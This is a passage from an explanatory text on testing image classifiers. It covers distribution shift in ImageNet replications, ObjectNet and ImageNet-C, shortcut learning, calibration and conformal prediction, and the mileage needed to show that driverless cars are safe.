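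The limits serve as operating bounds for the network, but it still has to be tested throughout the range within them. Hu and colleagues sampled the whole range of each alteration, and this changed some results. One network ranked first for JPEG compression on an existing benchmark that uses five fixed settings, but came fifth of seven on accuracy across the range that people tolerate.

The limits also apply only to images like those used to set them. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on CIFAR-10, so a new kind of image requires a new experiment with people. Because every test image is an altered copy of an existing photograph, a network could meet both requirements and still do badly on new photographs of other cars.

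## ImageNet classifiers tested on new images

Hu and colleagues tested networks on altered copies of existing photographs. Other researchers have taken or collected new photographs, mostly to test networks developed on ImageNet. These networks sort photographs into 1,000 classes, such as goldfish and thrones, and researchers usually score them on the same 50,000 test images. If a network gets 78% of those right, the random error in that figure is less than 0.4 percentage points. But on new photographs of the same kinds of object, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points in one study and by 40 to 45 points in another.

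Testing on the 50,000 images could not reveal these losses because the new photographs differed from those images. A difference between the images used to develop a system and the images it processes in use is called distribution shift. On a bottling line, an ageing lamp or a new supplier of caps causes such a shift.

### Collecting the test set a second time

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried to build a second test set as similar to the original as possible. They took photographs from a similar period from Flickr, the source of the original images, using similar search terms. At least ten workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, then looked at each photograph and decided whether it showed the named object. The fraction who said it did is the photograph's selection frequency. The researchers picked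 ten photographs per class, 10,000 in total, so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original images.

| Classifier | Original images | New images | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (best on the original images) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 11.8 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

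Fisher vectors are the only method in the test from before neural networks took over. Engineers designed the features it measures, and only the final classifier learns from examples. It lost about as many points as the networks did, so this kind of loss is not limited to neural networks.

With 10,000 images, the random error is about one percentage point, far too small to explain the losses. Even 400 of the new images would have been enough to detect ResNet-152's loss, because the random error would have been under five points. Another 50,000 images from the original source would not have revealed it.

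Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − true rate, old source) + (true rate, old source − true rate, new source) + (true rate, new source − new score)

The difference between a network's error on the original test set and on the new one has three parts. The first is the gap between its error on the original test set and its error over all the images the original source could supply. The second is the difference in its error between the two sources, and the third is random error from sampling the new images. The first part would be large if researchers had spent years choosing designs that happened to suit those particular 50,000 original images. The latest networks should then have lost the most accuracy on the new images, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. Each point of accuracy gained on the original images came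 with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones. Overuse of the original test set could still account for an equal loss in every network, but Recht and colleagues considered a difference between the two sources the most likely cause.

### Harder photographs with the same votes

To see how much the choice of photographs mattered, Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same pool. One contained only photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected, and the other contained the ten that workers selected most often in each class.

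| New test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Most often selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from Flickr, but average accuracy varies by 14 points across them. A buyer who knows only that a supplier tested a network on 10,000 correctly labelled photographs therefore knows little about its error rate on other images.

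The matched set was also harder than its selection frequencies suggest. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced this to the small number of votes per photograph. Suppose 90% of all workers would select a clear photograph and 70% would select a less clear one. Suppose also that three-quarters of ImageNet's photographs are clear, because its creators had already filtered them, compared with a quarter of the new pool's. Among photographs that got nine votes out of ten, 91% of ImageNet's would be clear but only 52% of the new pool's, because many less clear photographs in the new pool would get nine votes by chance. If more workers voted, the average selection frequency would be about 88% for these ImageNet photographs and 80% for the new ones.

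Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each photograph and found a difference in the expected direction, with 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this difference left only 3.6 of the 11.7 lost points unexplained, with a margin of 1.5. Some of the rest may come from photographs with more than one correct label. Anzaku (2024) reports in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* that earlier work had suggested the two sets contain different proportions of these photographs.

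The correction makes the networks look less fragile, because most of the loss came from harder photographs, but the original score is still no better a guide to how they will perform in use. Recht and colleagues unknowingly collected harder images even though they were trying to copy a well-documented test set, and a factory that collects "typical" photographs will usually take less care. People may not notice the difference either. In a similar experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures, people did about equally well on the old and new images that networks found hardest.

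### Household objects in unusual positions

For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid almost 6,000 people to photograph objects at home. An app told them which of four rooms to use, which of 50 ways to turn the object and which of three camera angles to use, all chosen at random. The instructions were meant to produce pictures unlike those people usually post, in which a chair, for example, stands upright in a place where chairs belong. After checking, 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object remained.

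ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet. On those classes, six networks released between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, and ResNet-152 got 29% right. Seven people who were asked which objects were present answered correctly about 95% of the time, although the conditions were not quite the same. In some ways the photographs were easier than ImageNet's, because the objects were mostly in the centre of the picture and rarely covered.

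Barbu and colleagues attribute much of the loss in accuracy to the room, rotation and camera angle. They report a difference of 15 points between the best and worst rooms. But they ranked the rooms separately for each class before averaging, which produces a gap even if the room has no effect. With about 40 photographs of a class in each room, chance alone could produce a gap of 10 to 15 points. The evidence that the room matters is therefore weak, though the total loss is far too large to be due to chance.

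Retraining on a few of the new photographs helped less than usual. When the researchers retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 with eight photographs per class, its accuracy rose from 29% to 39%. With 64 per class, it reached 50%. On 11 other datasets, eight photographs per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average.

Even this test has too few photographs to cover every case. The 313 classes and 600 combinations of room, rotation and angle make 187,800 cases, more than three times the number of photographs. The average also hides large differences between classes. ResNet-152 recognised 60% to 80% of plungers and drills but under 5% of plates and pitchers.

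### Fog, blur and noise added by computer

Taking new photographs is slow, and someone has to label them. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, avoided the labelling by damaging ImageNet's existing test images to create ImageNet-C. They used 15 kinds of damage, including noise, motion blur, frost, fog and low contrast, each at five levels of severity. Applying the 75 combinations to 50,000 images gives 3.75 million tests.

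Some kinds of damage are harder to cope with than others, so the benchmark divides each network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For damage of type c,

corruption error = (sum of the network's error rates over the five levels) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates over the five levels)

A second measure subtracts the error rate on undamaged images from each error rate, leaving only the increase caused by the damage. The table gives averages over all 15 kinds of damage, with AlexNet set to 100.

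| Network | Error on undamaged images | Corruption error | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 made fewer errors than AlexNet on damaged images, but only because it made fewer on undamaged ones. Damage added slightly more errors to ResNet-50's total than to AlexNet's. Larger and newer designs did better. Evening out each image's local contrast beforehand, a classical technique, also helped a little, lowering ResNet-50's corruption error from 76.7 to 74.5.

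Hendrycks and Dietterich also made short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. When the image gradually changed size, the top answer of ResNet-18, a smaller network, changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time, or four or five times over 30 frames. Each time, at least one of the two answers must be wrong. A network whose answers flip back and forth can be right at both ends of a range and wrong in the middle, so engineers cannot test it only under the worst conditions.

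None of these tests involves an attacker. Small changes designed to fool a particular network can also cause errors, but a network trained to resist such changes lost as much accuracy as expected on Recht's new CIFAR-10 images.

### Elephant skin on a cat

The retests measure how much accuracy networks lose but reveal little about which rules they had learned. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) looked for one of these rules directly. They made 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks sorted the pictures into 16 classes, and the researchers counted the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

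People chose the shape in 95.9% of these answers and ResNet-50 in 22.1%. ResNet-50 classified the cat as an Indian elephant, with a confidence score of 64%. Accuracy on ImageNet did not predict this behaviour. AlexNet makes far more errors on ImageNet than ResNet-50 but chose the shape more often, 42.9% of the time.

Texture is a good guide to an image's class on ImageNet. A network restricted to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to contain the shape of most objects, had the right class among its top five guesses for 70% of the test images. Geirhos and colleagues made texture useless as a guide by repainting the training images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. A network of the same design as before, trained on the repainted images, chose shape over texture 81% of the time. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training images.

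### How a test set shares the shortcut

Texture is an example of a shortcut, a rule that works on the usual test images but fails when conditions change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated another in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, using pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network trained on these images did well on new pictures arranged the same way, but no better than guessing when the shapes were elsewhere, because it had learned their positions.

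At least three rules fit the original pictures. A network could use the shape, the position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules give the right answer every time on pictures from the same source, so no test on those pictures can distinguish them.

The bottling line could have the same problem. Suppose workers photograph all the capped bottles in the morning and all the capless ones in the afternoon, when sunlight makes the dark screen slightly brighter. They mix the photographs, train a network on most of them and keep 3,000 for testing. A network that uses only the brightness of the screen classifies all 3,000 correctly. The rule of three puts its error rate below 1 in 1,000, which is correct for photographs taken this way. On the line, though, the network will pass every capless bottle that arrives in the morning. Testing it on ten capless bottles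 photographed in the morning would reveal this fault, which another 300,000 photographs from the original sessions would miss.

Shortcuts in real datasets are harder to guess. The 2020 review describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others. Larger datasets do not necessarily remove such cues, because the extra images often contain them too. A good average score can also hide errors concentrated in one group of patients.

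Engineers can sometimes tell from a network's design that it won't learn a particular shortcut. The star-and-moon network had separate weights for each pixel, so it could easily learn positions. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, which would have prevented the position shortcut, according to the review. Engineers have the same kind of knowledge about a threshold, but here it covers only one of an unknown number of failure modes.

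### Equal scores from different networks

Training usually starts from random weights and presents the images in random order, so training twice on the same images produces two different networks. If several rules fit the images equally well, one network may rely more on shape and the other more on position, but both will get the same test score. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification, meaning that the training images and the test score do not determine which network training produces. They showed that networks with equal scores can behave differently in stress tests, which deliberately change the conditions.

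Similar differences appear between networks with different designs or training images. DenseNet-161 and ResNeXt-50 have the same error rate on undamaged ImageNet images, but ResNeXt-50 makes slightly more errors on damaged ones. Geirhos and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on ordinary images and another on both ordinary and repainted images, with a final round on ordinary ones. The two networks had almost equal ImageNet accuracies, at 76.1% and 76.7%. The first scored 70.7 and the second 75.1 when used as the basis for a system that locates objects in another collection of photographs.

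Retraining resets the count of clean tests to zero. The stress tests have to be repeated because, due to underspecification, a retrained network can match the old one's score on the ordinary test set and still do worse on the stress tests. Engineers could instead try to show that the training procedure reliably produces good networks, but then each trained network counts as only one test. If ten networks from ten training runs all pass, up to 26% of future runs could still produce a network that fails. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 training runs without a failure, each with its own full set of stress tests. Testing only the network that will go into service is usually cheaper.

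### Losses that follow a line

Despite these results, a buyer who chose a network by its original test score would still have chosen a good one. Networks that did better on ImageNet's original images almost always did better on Recht's new ones. PNASNet fell from first place to third, and ResNet-152 stayed in 21st place.

The size of the loss was predictable too. Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of why this might happen. Give each photograph a difficulty τ and each network a skill s, and let the network be right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ, as in the equation for contrast and noise, turns a number of standard deviations into a fraction of a bell curve. If the difficulties themselves follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the network's accuracy a satisfies

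Φ⁻¹(a) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, turning an accuracy back into a number of standard deviations. If the new photographs are harder on average but vary as much as the old ones, only μ changes. Φ⁻¹(a) then falls by the same amount for every network.

The scores fit this model well. For the five classifiers in the first table, Φ⁻¹(a) falls by 0.31 to 0.36, although their original accuracies range from 35% to 83%. For a network with 80% accuracy on the original images, subtracting about 0.34 from Φ⁻¹(0.80) = 0.84 gives 0.50, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 69% on the new images. Recht and colleagues did not present the model as the true explanation, and other models would give a similar line.

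*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern in other tasks, including classifying satellite images and identifying wild animals. Accuracy on the shifted images was strongly correlated with accuracy on the familiar ones across different network designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

A line like this can reduce the amount of testing needed. A company that has tested several networks on images from both an old and a new factory can use the line to estimate the next network's accuracy in the new factory from its accuracy in the old one. But someone must first collect and label images from the new factory, because the line is different for each change in the images. The change in accuracy on Recht's three test sets ranged from −11.8 to +2.1 points. The line also predicts only average accuracy, so it cannot bound the error rate for bottles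 under a failing lamp.

The pattern breaks in some cases. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some kinds of computer-made damage to CIFAR-10 images and for a dataset of tissue samples. On ImageNet-C, DenseNet-121 makes fewer errors than ResNet-50 on damaged images but more on undamaged ones. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained only on repainted images is a clearer exception. It got 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet images right, compared with 76.1% for the standard network, so an engineer who relied on this pattern would have rejected it as worse in all conditions. Yet it did better than the standard network under almost every kind of distortion they tried except blur.

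### Image-language models in 2025 and 2026

The networks in those studies choose from a fixed list of classes. Today's large image-language models can answer open-ended questions about a picture, and they are trained on far more data. They make fewer gross errors but are still weak at simple perception.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and could solve every family given several tries. But when models had to answer correctly every time, across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8%. The highest score was 92.4%. *Google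 DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes that score to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Part of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The test matters because these models, unlike the bottle checks, can give different answers to the same image, so testers have to repeat each question as well as collect new ones. The number of families also limits the precision of the scores. With 136 families, a score of 92% has a margin of error of four or five points.

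The error rates do not apply to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, much like Zendel's choice of hazards. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols.

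Other recent tests also link models' failures to perception. *VRIQ* (2026), which uses visual puzzles, attributes about 56% of failures to perception alone, 43% to perception and reasoning together, and only 1% to reasoning alone. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses across 2,876 questions that ordinary people can reliably answer. In *Pixels, Patterns, but No Poetry* (2025), training the image-processing part of a model quickly improved its results on a set of visual tasks, while training the language part did not.

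*HueManity* (Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues, 2025) tested nine image-language models on fine visual detail. They did much worse than both people and a ResNet-50 trained for the task. A factory therefore cannot assume that a larger, more capable model will inspect parts better than a small specialised one.

*Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2026) reports that models sometimes reach the right answer after misreading important parts of the picture. A test that checks only the final answer counts these cases as successes, although the same misreading could produce a wrong answer to another question about the picture.

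## Confidence scores as a warning of error

If a vision system could flag its own errors, many unforeseen failures would do no harm. The bottling line could send every doubtful bottle to a person, whether the cause was a fading lamp, foam or something no engineer had thought of. Classical software can flag likely errors when it measures their source. Most neural networks attach a confidence score to each answer. Many errors have low scores, but some have high scores, and engineers have to test the network to find out how often this happens.

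### Classical software that checks its own result

In the 1992 paper, Haralick described how an algorithm can estimate whether its result is reliable. It measures the noise in the image and calculates how uncertain that noise makes the result. If the uncertainty exceeds the user's limit, or if the image violates the method's assumptions, the algorithm marks the result as unreliable.

Stereo vision is a convenient example because its distance formula, Z = f × B / d, is short. If the measured shift d between the two pictures has a standard deviation of σ_d pixels, the distance Z has a standard deviation of about

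σ_Z = Z² × σ_d / (f × B)

With the earlier values of f = 700 and B = 0.5 m, and a σ_d of half a pixel, σ_Z is 0.14 m for an object 10 m away and 3.6 m for one 50 m away. If the user can tolerate a σ_Z of 1 m, the software should reject any distance beyond about 26 m. In a noisier image, σ_d might be a whole pixel, and the limit drops to about 19 m. The software can calculate this limit for each image without any labelled examples.

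The formula covers only errors caused by noise. If the software matches a railing 10 m away with the one next to it, it may calculate a distance of 12.5 m with an uncertainty of only 0.22 m. To catch this error, the software has to check the assumption that only one patch matches, for example by searching for a second patch that fits almost as well.

Haralick wanted engineers to test an algorithm's self-check as well as its measurements. A misdetection occurs when the algorithm marks a bad result as reliable, and a false alarm occurs when it marks a good result as unreliable. A stricter limit for accepting results causes fewer misdetections and more false alarms, so he proposed plotting one against the other at each level of noise. Engineers would then measure accuracy only on the results that the algorithm accepts.

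### How a network computes its score

A network that classifies images ends by computing one number for each class, called a logit. A formula called softmax turns the logits z₁ to z_K into positive scores that add up to 1:

score for class k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

The network's answer is the class with the highest score, and that score is its confidence. If the logits are 4 for "cap" and 1 for "no cap", softmax gives "cap" a score of 95%.

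Nothing in this formula makes the score fall when an image is unfamiliar. The scores must add up to 1 across the listed classes, so for a picture of a glove on the conveyor, the formula still divides the total between "cap" and "no cap". Only the differences between logits matter, so logits of −6 and −9 also give 95%, even if values this low mean the image resembles neither class.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a stronger result for a very common type of network. A ReLU network is built from units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It therefore divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. If we multiply almost any input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters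 a region that extends to infinity. There, the gap between the top two logits grows in proportion to the distance the input moves, and the confidence approaches 100%. With two classes, a gap of 3 gives 95% confidence, 6 gives 99.8%, and 9 gives 99.99%.

The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values cannot grow without limit. But it shows that the design of these networks does not guarantee low confidence far from the training data. Some other classifiers do guarantee this, such as the radial basis function network, which scores an input by its distance from stored examples. Hein and colleagues proved that it gives all classes nearly equal scores when the input is far from all of those examples. They also trained ordinary networks to give low scores to images of random noise, which lowered confidence on some other unfamiliar images too.

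### Measuring calibration

Calibration is agreement between confidence scores and how often the answers are right. If a network is well calibrated, about 80% of its answers with a score of 80% are correct. To measure the disagreement, testers sort labelled images into groups by score and compare each group's average score with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of images in each group:

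calibration error = Σ (images in group / all images) × |accuracy − average score|

The table works through an invented test of 1,000 images.

| Score | Images | Average score | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 0.5 points | 45 |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 2.0 points | 60 |
| 90–100% | 700 | 98% | 93% | 5 points | 3.5 points | 49 |
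| Total | 1,000 | 90.6% | 84.6% | | 6.0 points | 154 |

This network is overconfident, with a calibration error of 6%. If a person checks every image where the network's confidence is below 90%, they review 300 images and catch 105 of the 154 errors, but miss the other 49.

Correcting the scores would not catch any of those 49. Engineers could change the top group's score from 98% to 93%, which would be more accurate, but the group would still contain the same images. To warn of errors, scores must be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and calibration does not measure that. A network that gave every image a score of 84.6% would have a calibration error of zero, but its scores would be useless for finding errors.

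Calibration also takes many images to check at high scores, where it matters most. A score of 99.9% implies one error in 1,000 images. By the rule of three, it takes 3,000 images with such scores, and no errors among them, to confirm with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than that.

### From overconfidence to better designs

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that accurate new networks were much worse calibrated than older ones. On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, the calibration error was 4.9% for LeNet, a small early design, and 16.5% for ResNet-110, which has 110 layers. The paper's explanation is that a large network soon classifies almost every training image correctly, after which training can improve its objective only by pushing the scores closer to 100%.

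They also found a simple correction, temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T before applying softmax. Engineers choose T using labelled images kept out of training. With T = 2, the gap of 3 between "cap" and "no cap" becomes 1.5, and the confidence falls from 95% to 82%. Temperature scaling reduced ResNet-110's calibration error to 1.3% and, on ImageNet, reduced ResNet-152's from 5.5% to 1.9%. It doesn't change the network's answers, and with only two classes it doesn't change how the images rank by confidence either. On the bottling line, it would therefore catch no extra errors unless the factory also sent more bottles to a person.

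The correction depends on the images used to choose T. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) applied 80 combinations of damage type and severity to test images, using the method of Hendrycks and Dietterich. After temperature scaling, calibration error was low for slight damage but rose considerably as the damage got worse. Ensembles, which average the scores of several networks trained from different random starting weights, did better, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Most of the methods still gave high scores to completely unfamiliar images, for example when networks trained on handwritten digits were shown pictures from a set that contained no digits.

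*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) compared 180 networks. Some of the newest, including Vision Transformers (a design borrowed from language processing), were both accurate and well calibrated, and their calibration worsened more slowly on damaged images. More training data did not explain this. One ResNet's calibration error after temperature scaling stayed at about 1.85% when its initial training set grew from 1.3 million to 300 million images.

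Minderer and colleagues also asked which network a user should choose if one is more accurate and the other better calibrated. They assigned a fixed penalty to each doubtful image the user set aside and a higher penalty to each error. In their comparisons, the more accurate network had the lower total penalty unless the user set aside more than about 70% of the images.

The measured calibration error depends on how testers group the images, and small groups exaggerate it. If a perfectly calibrated network gives ten images confidence scores of 90%, it will classify all ten correctly about 35% of the time, which looks like a 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy.

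### Calibration in 2025 and 2026

Some of the most accurate recent networks are instead underconfident on familiar images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that ConvNeXt classifies 86.2% of ImageNet images correctly but has a calibration error of 9.4%, compared with 3.8% for a less accurate Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling lowers ConvNeXt's calibration error to 1.6%.

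But underconfidence can be useful when conditions change. Accuracy usually falls faster than confidence, so a network that was underconfident at first may end up about right. On the new ImageNet photographs that Recht and colleagues collected, the calibration errors of the recent networks fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while those of older networks rose by 1.6 to 5.1. Correcting the underconfidence beforehand removes this benefit. For a network called EVA, temperature scaling increased the calibration error by 1.8 points on badly damaged images and by 3.4 points at the worst level of damage. Tuning the scores on clean images may therefore make them less reliable when conditions worsen, for example when a lamp fails.

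Findings from ImageNet may not carry over to other kinds of images either. On four sets of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks on eight tasks with real changes in conditions, such as new X-ray scanners and different stains on tissue samples. Networks that started from foundation models (large networks already trained on broad collections of images) were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and using ensembles improved the calibration of both kinds. Tuning the scores with unrelated pictures of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images, also helped single networks but often did harm with ensembles. Improving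 calibration under changed conditions often made it worse under familiar ones.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that, for satellite images, temperature scaling tuned on clean data cannot correct for changes absent from that data. It also reports that rejecting predictions with low confidence scores does not avoid errors made with high confidence.

### Finding errors and unfamiliar images

Researchers also use AUROC to measure how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared 20 ways to compute such a score. The table shows some of the average AUROCs over 77 sets of damaged or unusual ImageNet images.

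| Method | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence score | 85.4% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| TrustScore | 82.6% | 83.6% | 80.7% |
| ViM | 70.7% | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| Deep kNN | 49.4% | 52.5% | 68.4% |
| CANARY (Shin and Kim) | 85.5% | 85.8% | 84.1% |

ViM and Deep kNN detect unfamiliar images. They predict errors less well than the ordinary confidence score because a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a typical one. For ViT-B/16, Deep kNN predicts errors no better than guessing.

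CANARY adds a little information to the ordinary score. It takes the numbers the network computes just before the logits, removes the main patterns of variation, and measures how far the remainder is from that of training images in the predicted class. It did at least as well as the ordinary score in 382 of 385 tests, though the improvement was usually small. It cannot detect an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class, such as an image of foam shaped exactly like a cap.

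An AUROC of 85% is too low for a safety check. If the scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that catches 99% of the errors would also reject about 80% of the correct answers. Catching 99% of the errors while rejecting only 1% of the correct answers would require an AUROC of about 99.95%. A network that only detects caps may separate correct from wrong answers much better than one that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, but the factory would have to measure that.

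Detectors do better at their own task of recognising unfamiliar images, but they still miss many difficult ones. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) identified 655 photographs in ImageNet's test set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish that the original annotators had labelled as an electric ray. With each detector set to accept 95% of the familiar images, every combination of network and detector also accepted at least 51% of the 655 unfamiliar ones. For networks trained on ImageNet's labels, the figure was at least 64%.

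These photographs are harder than most unfamiliar images because they had already misled people. With EVA-02, a recent network, the best detector accepted them 3.8 times as often as images in NINCO, an earlier collection. Even so, the setting creates a lot of work for a factory. At ten bottles a second, rejecting 5% of familiar images means sending a person one good bottle every two seconds.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

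Conformal prediction turns a network's scores into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. The guarantee holds even if the scores are badly calibrated.

Suppose a factory wants the set to contain the correct label 99% of the time. Workers label 999 images that they did not use for training. For each image, they subtract the network's score for the correct label from 1. They sort the results and take the 990th smallest, q. For a new image, the set contains every label for which 1 minus the network's score is no higher than q.

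If q is 0.7, a label needs a score of at least 30%. A bottle with 90% for "cap" and 10% for "no cap" gets one label. A bottle with 65% and 35% gets both, and the line sends it to a person. (If q is below 0.5, some bottles may get no label, and a person checks those too.)

The proof needs only one assumption, that the new image comes from the same source as the 999. The new image's value is then equally likely to take any place in the order of all 1,000, so it is among the 990 smallest with a probability of at least

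990 / 1,000 = 99%

This guarantee is an average over all conditions. If 2% of bottles pass under a failing lamp, the set could contain the right answer for only half of those bottles and for all the others, and the overall rate would still be 99%. To get the guarantee at each lamp level, the factory has to label separate images for each one. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 images per condition, or 9,900 for the 100 combinations of lamp, position and supplier in the first section.

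That number is low because the guarantee also averages over the different sets of 99 images the workers might collect. For one particular set, by the same rule of three, we can be 95% confident only that the right answer is included at least 97% of the time.

The guarantee also does not hold under distribution shift. If the lamp fades after the workers have collected their images, new images no longer come from the same source, and their values may exceed q far more than 1% of the time.

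The guarantee can also be too weak to be a useful warning. A network that is right 99.9% of the time already meets a 99% guarantee with its top answer alone, so it may flag none of its errors. To ensure that at most 1% of the network's errors go unflagged, the factory would need a 99.999% guarantee and at least 99,999 labelled images to set q.

### The cost of testing a rejection rule

Suppose the network gets 1 image in 1,000 wrong, and the factory wants to show that its rejection rule catches at least 99% of those errors. Images the network gets right provide no evidence about this, so the rule of three applies only to the errors. The rejection rule has to catch about 300 errors without missing one, and collecting 300 errors takes about 300,000 images. If it misses one, the factory needs about 473 errors in total, or about 473,000 images, to show the same thing.

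More accurate networks need more images, because their errors are rarer.

| Network's error rate | Images needed for 300 errors | Rate of unflagged errors if the rule catches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 million | 1 in 1 million |

The middle column is the number of images the rule of three requires for the rate in the last column. A good rejection rule can make the line a hundred times safer, but proving that it does takes as many images as proving that a network without one errs only once in 100,000.

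The camera takes 300,000 pictures in about one shift, but labeling them would take one person about 167 hours at two seconds per picture. The pictures should also come from many shifts.

Engineers can also use the same 300 errors to set the cut-off. If they place it just above the highest score among those errors, they can be 95% confident that it will catch at least 99% of future errors from the same source. But if one of the 300 errors scores 99.9%, the line will have to reject every bottle that scores 99.9% or less, which may be most of the bottles.

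Workers could produce errors faster by dimming the lamp until the network fails. Those 300 errors would show how well the rule works under a dim lamp, but errors with other causes may have much higher confidence scores. Staged tests are more useful when engineers know the cause of the failure. For the stereo software, they can photograph 300 different sets of railings that cause false matches and check whether the search for a second match catches these errors.

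## Driverless cars: rare failures and hundreds of millions of miles

In the United States, about one person dies for every 92 million miles of driving. To show that a driverless car has a lower death rate, its makers have to measure an event far rarer than a misread bottle cap, and they cannot stage 300 examples of it. They also cannot control what appears on a public road the way a factory controls its lamps.

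### The RAND estimate

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. They treated each mile as an independent test and used the same calculation as the rule of three. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the distance without a death needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below F is

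n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads, so F is 0.0000000109 deaths per mile and n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

A run without a death shows only that the rate is below a limit. To estimate the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, testers have to count deaths. The random error in a count of x is about √x, so they need 1.96√x to equal 0.2x, which gives x = 96. At the death rate for human drivers, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to count 96 deaths. The table also shows the results for less serious events.

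| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no events occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

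(The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement.)

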